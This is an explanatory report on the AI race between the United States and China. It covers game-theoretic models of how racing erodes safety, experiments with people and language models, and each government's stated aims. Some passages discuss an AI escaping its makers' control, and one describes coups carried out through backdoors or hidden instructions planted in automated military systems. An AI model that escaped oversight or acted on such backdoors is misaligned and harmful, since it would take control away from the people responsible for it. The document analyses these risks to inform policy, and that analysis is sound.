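# The AI race between states: how likely a less careful state is to reach transformative AI first, and what could be done about it

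## What is the fear, and what does "first" mean?

The AI race between states is the competition, mainly between the United States and China, to build AI powerful enough to change the world economy and the balance of power. The fear is that the first state to build it may be more reckless than its rivals, intend to harm them, or have a government too weak to keep control of it.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes two outcomes that people fear. A malevolent actor might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, or a merely incautious one might build an AI that escapes its control. Either could end in catastrophe. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States in 2024 to compete fiercely for the lead and feared, among other things, that very advanced AI could make totalitarian rule last.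 Rendall and his co-authors reply that an American monopoly could also empower dictators at home, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether such AI would pursue the right goals.

### The terms

Transformative AI is any kind of AI that changes the economy and the balance of power about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by its ability instead, as AI that does nearly all mental work at least as well as skilled people. Rendall and colleagues think that AGI could have consequences on the scale of the Industrial Revolution or beyond, but AGI and transformative AI need not arrive together. A narrower system that automated only scientific research might transform an economy, and an AGI might change very little for a time if it cost too much to run widely.

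Definitions of AGI also differ, so two states could each claim to have reached it first. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by a large international group of researchers, defines AGI as AI that performs at least as well as humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues require only most tasks, but compare AI with the most competent humans. They cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts put even odds on AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasters have since quickly brought their estimates forward, many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few scholars maintain that it is already here.

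Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, perhaps as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. In US federal use, the term can now also mean AI in general. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order takes its definition from an existing statute, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. That definition would include a spam filter. Agencies still mix the old and new terms. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative to strengthen the AI supply chain, calls it the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence"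 but then uses "AI" four times. A foreign official who took that phrase in its older sense would think the department had announced a programme to build superintelligence.

Alignment, in the narrow sense, means making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. Bengio and colleagues define it more widely, to cover the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The narrow sense is more useful for discussing a race between states because it separates whether an AI obeys from whether the person it obeys is decent, so an AI that faithfully serves a tyrant counts as aligned.

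Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its makers' wishes in a way they can no longer stop. The Safety Report's glossary also requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, whereas the passage that *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes from the report describes regaining control as "either extremely costly or impossible". If regaining control is extremely costly but still possible, a government can still act, and preparation is worth paying for.

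A state might obtain transformative AI without being among the first to build it. Training and running AI takes computing power, or compute, most of which comes from specialised chips. These chips are physical and scarce, but training produces model weights, the numbers that make up a finished model, and the file that holds them can be copied for almost nothing. Anyone with the file and enough compute can run the model. Some developers let anyone download the weights, which makes the model an open-weight model. Others keep the weights secret, but a rival can still train its own model on the stronger model's answers, a method known as distillation.

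### Less careful, ill-meaning and unstable states

People who worry about the wrong state reaching transformative AI first often confuse two dangers. One is that a less careful state would accept a higher chance of accident or loss of control in order to be first. The other is that an ill-meaning state would use AI it controls to dominate or oppress others. Bengio and colleagues draw a similar line between malfunction, in which a system fails to operate as its developer or user intended, and malicious use, in which someone deliberately uses it to cause harm.

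Even a government that wants only to keep its country independent might cancel three months of safety tests if its intelligence service reported that a rival was six months away from AGI. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think officials in that position might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. If they did lose control, the accident would affect their own citizens as well as everyone else.

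A careful dictator is the opposite case. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that even dictators today rely on a coalition of supporters to run the state and put down uprisings, and those supporters can desert. A completely loyal automated army and police force would end that dependence. A ruler who wanted this would have good reason to take his time over alignment, since an AI that ignored its makers would threaten him before it threatened anyone abroad. He might well test for longer than a democracy in a hurry, and the danger is that he would succeed in building an AI that obeys him.

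The difference affects what outsiders should do. Sharing alignment research with the frightened government makes an accident less likely, but sharing it with the dictator gives him AI that obeys him more reliably. Rivals can also negotiate about preventing an accident, since it would hurt all of them. A ruler bent on domination has much less reason to bargain away the means to it. Some states may be both careless and ill-meaning, and sharing the research with them would reduce the risk of an accident while also making their AI more useful for domination.

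Instability is another trait that matters. A careful and well-meaning government may reach transformative AI first and soon afterwards lose it, through a coup, a weak chain of command or a civil conflict, to someone who is neither careful nor well-meaning. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that automated militaries could make coups more likely. Plotters would have less need to win over soldiers if they could take over the systems that command the weapons, through a backdoor, instructions hidden by an insider, or a cyberattack. The plotters might be foreign enemies, employees of the company that built the system, or leaders already in office who want to stay there (a "self-coup"). Rich and stable countries have such companies and leaders too, so the risk is not confined to fragile states.

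### Why arriving first might matter

The leader is the state closest to transformative AI, the follower is the next closest, and the lead is the time the follower needs to get to where the leader is now. With most technologies, a lead of a few months hardly matters. People who fear the AI race assume that such a lead would matter, because AI can speed up AI research.

Rendall and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems help engineers write better algorithms, design better chips and produce more of them. The resulting systems are better at the same work, so they help build the next generation sooner. If the rounds keep getting faster, the result is what researchers call an intelligence explosion. Its early stages are arguably already visible in the share of AI engineering that coding agents now do.

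A short lead could become more important even if it stays the same length in time. MacAskill and Moorhouse show this mathematically for whole economies, but the same reasoning applies to any quantity whose growth accelerates. Suppose that country B's economy follows the curve *E*(*t*) = e^(*t*^*n*), with *n* greater than 1, so that its growth rate keeps rising. Country A follows the same curve but is ahead by a fixed time *c*. The ratio of A's economy to B's is then e^((*t* + *c*)^*n* − *t*^*n*). With *n* = 2 and *c* = 1, A's economy is about 20 times as large as B's at time 1 and about 150 times as large at time 2. Under ordinary exponential growth (*n* = 1), the ratio would stay at about 2.7.

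The result depends heavily on the length of the lead. If *c* is cut to a quarter, A is not quite three times as large as B at time 2. The example also assumes that B learns nothing from A. If B can copy A's discoveries, steal its weights or distil its models, *c* shrinks during the race and A may never get far ahead.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the possible end point of such a process a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that this level depends on the situation, since a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Bostrom had an AI in mind as the possible holder. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies the idea to states and adds that the holder must be able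 to keep its position indefinitely. Between states, the term in practice means a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on every rival.

It is not obvious how better software would give anyone power over a nuclear-armed country. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues worry that very advanced AI could locate a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make possible a missile defence that lets nothing through, so that the rival could no longer deter an attack. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe ways to gain power without an attack. The leading state could buy up rare earths and the best sites for power generation, build solar farms on the high seas or in space, file patents on an unprecedented scale, and shape international rules in its favour before others saw what was at stake. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to Russia, which expanded its territory fiftyfold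 between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because of better military technology, and remains powerful today largely because of that land.

All of this is still an assumption, though some people who fear a bad winner hold it confidently. Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thought it plausible that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider this less likely than supporters of racing generally believe. But governments act on what they fear as well as on what is true. *Demonstrating Restraint* argues that national security officials may grow more concerned about the threat even while its technical possibility remains "deeply uncertain", and that a state might risk nuclear war to avert it. This is how a security dilemma begins. The steps one state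 takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, and they respond in kind.

If the fear is that an ill-meaning state will dominate the others, "first" means first by a wide margin, because rivals that followed within weeks could probably resist it. An accident requires no lead, so for accidents "first" means early, before anyone has learned to make the technology safe. A careless state that arrived third could still lose control of its AI, unless the earlier arrivals had by then built defences or passed on what they knew about alignment.

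### Companies and governments

A phrase such as "China arrives first" is shorthand, because companies build the leading models. Governments fund those companies, restrict them, supply them with what they need or, in the extreme case, commandeer them. A 2020 survey, cited by Rendall and colleagues, found 72 research programmes on AGI in 37 countries, several of them led by people who dismissed safety concerns. The survey counted programmes that aimed to build AGI, whether or not they had the compute to do so.

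In the United States, the relation between the state and AI companies is mixed. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president heralded the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The same government restricts which chips American firms may sell to China, although it has repeatedly loosened the rules, for example to let Nvidia ship its H200 chips there under certain conditions. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, which would involve the state much more closely in the work than an accord with industry does.

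Companies also influence states. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called in August 2026 for action to speed up American innovation and slow down geopolitical rivals. According to Rendall and colleagues, much of the lobbying around the idea of a race comes from the technology industry. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a more extreme case, in which a company at the technological frontier builds its own automated military force, perhaps very quickly.

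How careful a state is depends on at least two groups: company managers, who decide how long to test a system, and officials, who decide whether to require testing. A state with a cautious government and a reckless company is in effect a less careful state, unless the government knows what the company is doing and can stop it in time. The government may not know, because a company could run a transformative system internally for months before its own government noticed, let alone a rival's.

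### What the answer turns on

Whether the fear justifies action depends on who is likely to reach transformative AI first, how careful each contender is, and what others can do to change the outcome and with what drawbacks. One option is a preventive measure, which aims to stop a rival from gaining a future capability, as opposed to responding to an attack about to happen. Examples are withholding chips and sabotage. Another option is an agreement, which needs verification, meaning ways for each party to check that the others are complying.

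An example with invented numbers, which leaves domination aside, shows how the three quantities interact. If a less careful state has a 30% chance of arriving first, and the chance of disaster is 20% if it does and 10% if its more careful rival does, the overall chance of disaster is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 10%, or 13%. Halving the less careful state's chance of arriving first lowers the total to 11.5%. But if the careful state can achieve this only by hurrying, and that raises its own risk from 10% to 12%, the total is 13.2%, slightly worse than if it had done nothing.

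## Why would a race make states less careful?

In the example at the end of the last section, a careful state raised its own risk from 10% to 12% by hurrying. People who study races expect hurrying to add risk because safety work takes time. Rendall and colleagues argue that unsafe AGI is quicker to build than safe AGI, and that a race would therefore leave less time for alignment research, pull money and people away from it, and make it harder for the United States and China to work on it together.

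That explains why a state could gain speed by cutting safety, but not how much safety it would give up, or why the state in front would give up any. Economists, political scientists and philosophers have built formal models to answer those questions.

### Two teams that can see each other

Most later work builds on a short model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The other teams build nothing and so do no harm.

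A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, its payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who builds the AI safely, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap *D*. If the leader has chosen safety *s*, the follower can do one of two things:

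- It can stay behind. The leader then wins, and the follower's expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can undercut. To get the higher score, it must choose a safety level just below *s* − *D*. It then wins, with an expected payoff of almost *s* − *D*.

The follower gains by undercutting the leader if *s* − *D* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. If the leader's safety is above *D*/*e*, the follower will therefore cut its own safety and take the lead. The leader is more capable, so it can retake the lead by cutting its safety slightly, and the follower then cuts again. This continues until the leader's safety reaches *D*/*e*, when the follower no longer gains by undercutting. If *D*/*e* is 1 or more, the leader can choose complete safety from the start and still keep its lead.

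When the leader is ahead by 0.3, it chooses more safety as *e* falls. With *e* = 1, it settles at a safety of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. With *e* = 0.5, its safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. With *e* = 0.3, its safety is 1 and there is no risk.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, with the same cap at 1. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, derive it as a special case of a more general model. They also give the follower's safety, which is (1 − *e*) times the leader's. At *D* = 0.3 and *e* = 0.5, the follower's safety is 0.3, which gives it the same score as the leader. The leader wins the tie but would lose if it added any more safety.

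Both teams would do better under a binding agreement to be completely safe. The leader would still win, and its payoff would rise from 0.6 to 1, while the follower's would rise from 0.3 to 0.5. At *e* = 1, however, the follower gets 0 with or without the agreement, so it has no reason to sign.

In the model, both teams have the same enmity. If their levels of enmity differed, the follower's would determine how careful the leader is, because the follower decides whether to undercut the leader on safety. A leader that hardly minded losing would still have to cut corners if the follower minded a great deal. A race can therefore make a careful state less careful without changing its values.

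### More teams and more information

With more than two teams, the relevant gap is the one between the best two, and it tends to shrink as teams join. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. Since safety can lower a team's score by at most 1 point, a high *μ* represents a technology in which skill matters more than cutting corners. The average gap between the top two of *n* teams is *μ*/(*n* + 1), so going from two teams to five halves it.

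They also vary what the teams know. If no team knows even its own capability, all of them choose the same safety *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, which adds *ε* × *s* × *e*/*μ* to its expected payoff. The reduction also subtracts *ε*/*n*, because the team might have won anyway and would now win with a less safe AI. The gain and the loss are equal at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), again capped at 1.

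Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 2:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In every row, adding teams or enmity either makes the outcome worse or leaves it unchanged. Surprisingly, knowledge is dangerous too. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind will neglect safety to stay ahead. Teams that don't know where they stand have neither incentive. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to this position, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Leading developers today know much more about how extra compute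 improves their systems.

The ranking of the lower two rows can change. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 1, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if everything is public. Adding teams can also lower the risk slightly when capabilities are private and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

### Luck, and what a rival knows

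In Armstrong's model, the team with the higher score always wins. Luck also matters in real research, so Emery-Xu and colleagues include it in their model, which is explicitly about states. Each state's chance of winning rises smoothly with its lead in score, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how steeply it rises. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning when decisiveness is 5 and a 99% chance when it is 50. Armstrong's model is the limiting case in which decisiveness is infinite.

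A race is usually safer when luck plays a large part in who wins. A state that cuts safety is certain to face the added risk if it wins, but when luck matters a lot, the cut only slightly raises its chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that effort matters more, relative to luck, as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ran from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much an extra year of effort would achieve. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed enough that the United States could forecast when it would have a bomb. It sharply increased funding and went on to hold the first test, although some of its physicists still worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

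Luck also affects whether it is dangerous for states to know each other's positions. If they learn that they are far apart, they relax, but if they learn that they are close, they cut corners. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6, and is safer below that. Their example of secrecy going wrong is the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles without showing them, the US Air Force privately concluded that it was far behind, and the United States built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose this and their other historical cases to illustrate the model, so the cases do not test it.

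They also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, since a state that loses the race may still run dangerous experiments along the way. When the loser's carelessness counts too, both states take less care, because each controls only part of the total risk and so gains less from its own restraint. By this account, Armstrong's figures are too low for a technology that could escape control in the trailing state's laboratory.

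### When safer technology makes a race riskier

In both models so far, a state chooses its level of safety only once. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), two states learn about a technology over several rounds. In each round, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Waiting is safer, but the rival may deploy in the meantime.

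Their best-known result is that making the powerful version safer can raise the total risk. In one of their examples, enmity is low (0.3) and one state is ahead. If each use of the most powerful version carries a risk of disaster above about 20%, neither state uses it while its dangers remain, and they deploy the weaker version only if the follower catches up. If the risk is below about 17%, both states deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage. With the draft's other settings, the total chance of disaster works out at about 4% when the risk per use is 25%, but about 16% when safety research has cut that risk to 15%. Even cutting the risk per use to 6% would leave the total at around 6%, higher than before the research.

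This effect occurs only if the states would otherwise have held back. If they are hostile enough to deploy the dangerous version anyway, making the technology safer reduces the risk. Safety research is therefore most likely to backfire when the states are only mildly hostile and the research makes a technology safe enough that they want to deploy it, but still dangerous.

Stafford and colleagues also disagree with Armstrong's model that a narrower gap is always more dangerous. In their model, the danger can be greatest when the follower is some way behind, hates losing (has high enmity), and has a crude version of the technology that might just work. If it catches up, it becomes more careful, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. If it falls hopelessly behind, it gives up. A follower with low enmity or a useless crude version holds back while it is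 behind and takes risks only once it draws level. More enmity never lowers the risk in any of these cases.

### A race without a finish line

An AI race may have no single deciding moment. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race without a finish line. It studies two profit-seeking firms rather than states, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might apply to the United States and China. Each firm can change its speed at any time, from a full stop to a maximum of 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and its likelihood stays the same or rises as the firm gets further ahead of safety knowledge.

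Two firms can sustain a safe pace because each can see and respond to what the other does, but this depends on how dangerous racing is compared with how profitable it is. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and *β* the rate at which its profit falls as its rival's capability grows. If the hazard of racing, suitably averaged, is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, each firm would slow down for its own sake, even if its rival never did, so universal racing is no longer stable. Between those limits, the firms may either keep a safe pace or race, and what each does depends on what it expects of the other. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

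A lower hazard can therefore turn a safe pace into a race, much as in the model of Stafford and colleagues. The result is worse here because there is no finish line, and firms that never stop racing eventually have a disaster. Faster safety research has the opposite effect, since a higher *g* lowers both limits. Fixing faults in a system that firms already want to rush out may encourage them to go faster, but research that raises the safe speed for everyone makes a shared pace easier to keep.

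The firms may also hide their progress. If there is a lag *L* between building a new model and releasing it, a cheating firm can build up a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival notices. With a six-month lag and *g* = 0.5, the lead would equal three months' work at full speed. For intermediate hazards, the firms can keep to a safe pace only if the lag is short enough. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumed that a firm that stops cannot start again. Under that assumption, very noisy monitoring can mean that neither firm ever stops, and disaster is certain if the firms have too little trust in each other's rationality.

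This is compatible with Armstrong's warning about too much information, because the two models differ in whether competitors can react to each other. In Armstrong's model, the teams choose once, so learning that a rival is close can only change how much risk they take. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that sees its rival slow down can slow down too. Transparency is therefore more useful to states if they can still react to what they learn, as they would need to in any negotiated pause.

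### How much of the racing comes from wanting to win?

A state or company might go too fast because it wants the prize, or because other people will bear most of the harm if something goes wrong. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate these motives with a model of three AI companies in one country. Each company chooses what share of its compute to spend on making its AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any company wipes out all three.

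Gan takes the starting numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the companies spend half their compute on capability research and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A shared rule that maximised their joint profits would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 6%.

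The companies accept another month of delay only if it cuts the cumulative hazard by enough. Under the common rule, a 0.25% cut is enough, while racing companies require 8.3%. Of that 8.3%, 0.25 percentage points come from ordinary impatience for profit, 0.5 from each company counting only a third of the danger it creates, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

It might seem to follow that the contest causes nearly all of the extra risk. But a company that ignores two thirds of the danger also responds more strongly to the prize, so the answer depends on which motive is taken away first. Gan calculates how much of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule is due to the contest:

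| Risk of catastrophe at full speed | Contest removed first | Contest removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

These figures rest on Gan's assumption that racing companies would spend half their compute on capability research, not on measurements of how companies behave. Gan sets the strength of the contest to produce that result, but no strength produces it if the risk of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. Surveys of AI researchers have given median estimates of 5 to 10% for catastrophe, though those estimates do not assume a race at full speed and so should be lower than Gan's.

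The case where one company slows down alone is more relevant to states. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the common rule would achieve. When Gan instead makes every company spend 25% of its compute on safety, up from 5%, they race harder and the risk falls only to 54%. The same safety work under the common rule would leave a risk of 4%.

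### What people and language models do in a race

All these results assume that players calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people competed in pairs in a simplified race. In each round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5, and Unsafe also paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won a prize but might then suffer a setback, and the risk was higher the more often that player had chosen Unsafe. For a player who always chose Unsafe, the chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

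Players had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe even in the riskiest group. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) gives the full payoffs. The winner gets a prize of 100 points, tied players share it, and a player who has a setback loses everything. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe tie and get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player has a 10% chance of a setback but otherwise wins the whole prize, for an average of about 99 points.

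Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. A player's general taste for risk did not predict Unsafe choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 players, and the clearest was imitation. If a rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same rose by roughly 80%. Players who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

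The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Being ahead made players less likely to choose Unsafe when both had just chosen Safe, but this result was barely significant, and it lost significance when the analysis left out the player's opening move. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it cannot show that competition itself made people less careful. A setback in the game hurt only the winner, whereas people fear an AI disaster that would hurt everyone. The most relevant finding for states is that players imitated each other. This suggests that visible recklessness spreads and that a careful opening may matter, although these players were individuals making quick choices for small stakes.

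Pham and colleagues gave the same game to seven language models and extended it to as many as five players. The models had no common strategy. Some with similar overall rates of Unsafe play responded quite differently to the risk, to a rival's moves and to their own position. Adding players did not consistently make play safer or less safe. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the score or miscalculated payoffs, and changing the labels for the two actions could change what a model did later. These results are poor evidence of how states would behave, but they give governments reason to be wary of a language model's advice on how to handle a rival.

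### Which conclusions survive?

Adding players to a race generally increases the risk. Armstrong's result holds for any number of teams, except in the case of private capabilities. In Gan's model, the risk rises from 53% with two companies to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Stafford and colleagues find that their main results hold with three states. A race that looks like a contest between two countries may involve several companies on each side, and those companies would still have reasons to race each other if the governments agreed to a truce.

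The pressure to cut corners is greatest when the winner takes everything. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of the race to AGI, assumes a large prize for the winner and little for anyone later. It finds conditions under which firms deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to end up worse off. The pressure eases if the prize depends less on arriving first. In Gan's model, making the contest half as decisive lowers the risk from 75% to 49%. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep to a safe pace indefinitely if the hazard is high enough. So racing does not have to end in recklessness, but it does push in that direction. How strongly it pushes depends on whether a lead of a few months is worth as much as Aschenbrenner thinks.

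Armstrong and colleagues assume that each unit of safety reduces a developer's speed by a full unit. If it reduces speed by only a fraction *k* of a unit, the same derivation gives a leader's safety of *D*/(*ke*), so halving *k* doubles the safety. With *D* = 0.3 and *e* = 1, lowering *k* from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 70% to 40%. A race would discourage precautions that only slow a developer down, such as long tests before release or a pause after a worrying result. It would not discourage alignment work that also makes a better product by getting an AI to do what its users want, and some of that work may not slow the developer at all. Slowing down does not automatically make development safer. In Gan's model, a slower pace helps only because safety researchers learn something in the extra months. If they learned nothing, it would just prolong the exposure to danger.

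The models are least realistic in treating each state or company as a single mind, with one level of enmity and one view of the risk. A president, a general and the head of an AI company may disagree about both, and a company can fear bankruptcy more than its government fears coming second. Officials may also misjudge a rival. If the leader in the race overestimates how much the follower minds losing, it will cut its safety further than it needs to. The basic mechanism still works as long as whoever controls the pace minds losing and believes that a rival is close. We cannot tell from this mechanism whether Washington and Beijing want the same prize. If they do not, their enmity, in the models' sense, may be lower than their rhetoric suggests.

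## Are the United States and China racing for the same thing?

In formal models of a race, every competitor wants the same prize, and the leader's caution depends on how much the follower minds losing it. The United States and China both want to be ahead in AI, but it is much less clear whether both want to be first to AGI or superintelligence. Even the US government's position has changed from one president to the next.

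### What Washington wants to win

The congressional commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024 explicitly made AGI the goal, but it only advises Congress. Officials under President Biden also had AGI in mind. According to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a report on the rivalry, they emphasized restricting China's access to technology because they assumed that AGI was possible and that the consequences would be irreversible if China achieved it first. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, policymakers worried in 2021 and 2022 about anyone misusing advanced AI, and only later worried mainly about China.

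President Trump talks about the race more bluntly. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), his executive order of that December, linked leadership in AI to "dominance across many domains". In July 2026 he told CNBC that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race", as IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026) reports. That September, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he played down the need for checks on AI because he did not want to give up the lead over China, and argued that winning would help deal with the risks.

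Trump's advisers have been more specific than he has, describing the goal as worldwide use of American technology rather than AGI. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that winning meant a world that runs on American technology. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Both statements appear in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article that draws on research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and three co-authors. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) quotes Krishnan's proposal to measure success by how much text American models running on American hardware process around the world.

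That is a contest for market share, which helps explain how the same government could promise to win the race and also let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. A government convinced that the first AGI would decide everything would be unlikely to do both. Rendall and colleagues take the chip sales as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

The leading American companies are closer to the commission's view. *Against racing to AGI* notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both say a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. They and their competitors also have the money to pursue it. JPMorganChase's analysts estimate that US firms spent $490 billion on AI in 2025. Much of that paid for data centres that also serve ordinary customers, so the figure does not show how much anyone is spending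 to reach AGI first.

### What Beijing wants to win

China's government has openly wanted to lead in AI since 2017, when the State Council, its cabinet, published a plan to catch up with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. American fears of losing an AI race began with that plan, according to Transformer.

Later documents are clearer about what officials hope to gain. The AI Plus initiative of August 2025 is a programme for spreading AI through the economy, and it does not mention AGI or superintelligence. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the initiative aims to integrate AI across 90% of the economy by 2030. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous plan, and has a chapter on computing power. Its only commitment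 on AGI is to "explore development paths". In November 2026, three government agencies published a plan to rebuild telecoms networks and the links between data centres around AI applications, according to ChinaTechNews' *How China Is Building an 'Intelligent Internet,' Writing Global AI Rules* (2026).

Chinese officials tend to compare AI with electricity rather than with the atomic bomb. The country's top economic planning body compared it to the steam engine and the internet, and the Chinese term for AGI translates more literally as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The Chinese scholar Jiang Yuhao also judged the United States by AI's economic effects. When Washington renamed AI "super intelligence", he objected that huge corporate spending had produced few productivity gains outside the technology sector, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New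 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

This policy suits China's circumstances. The country's population has shrunk for four years in a row, youth unemployment is about 19%, and advanced chips are in short supply. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese laboratories have too few chips and too little capital to bet everything on scaling up compute. Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, leaves open whether China follows its strategy "by choice or by necessity". If China follows it by necessity, the strategy might change once the country has enough chips.

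Chinese state funding follows a similar pattern. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* notes that the state-owned Bank of China has announced 1 trillion yuan for AI. That is roughly $140 billion over five years for the whole industry, from chips to robots. The yearly amount, about $28 billion, is around 6% of what US firms spent in 2025, though the bank is only one of several sources of state support.

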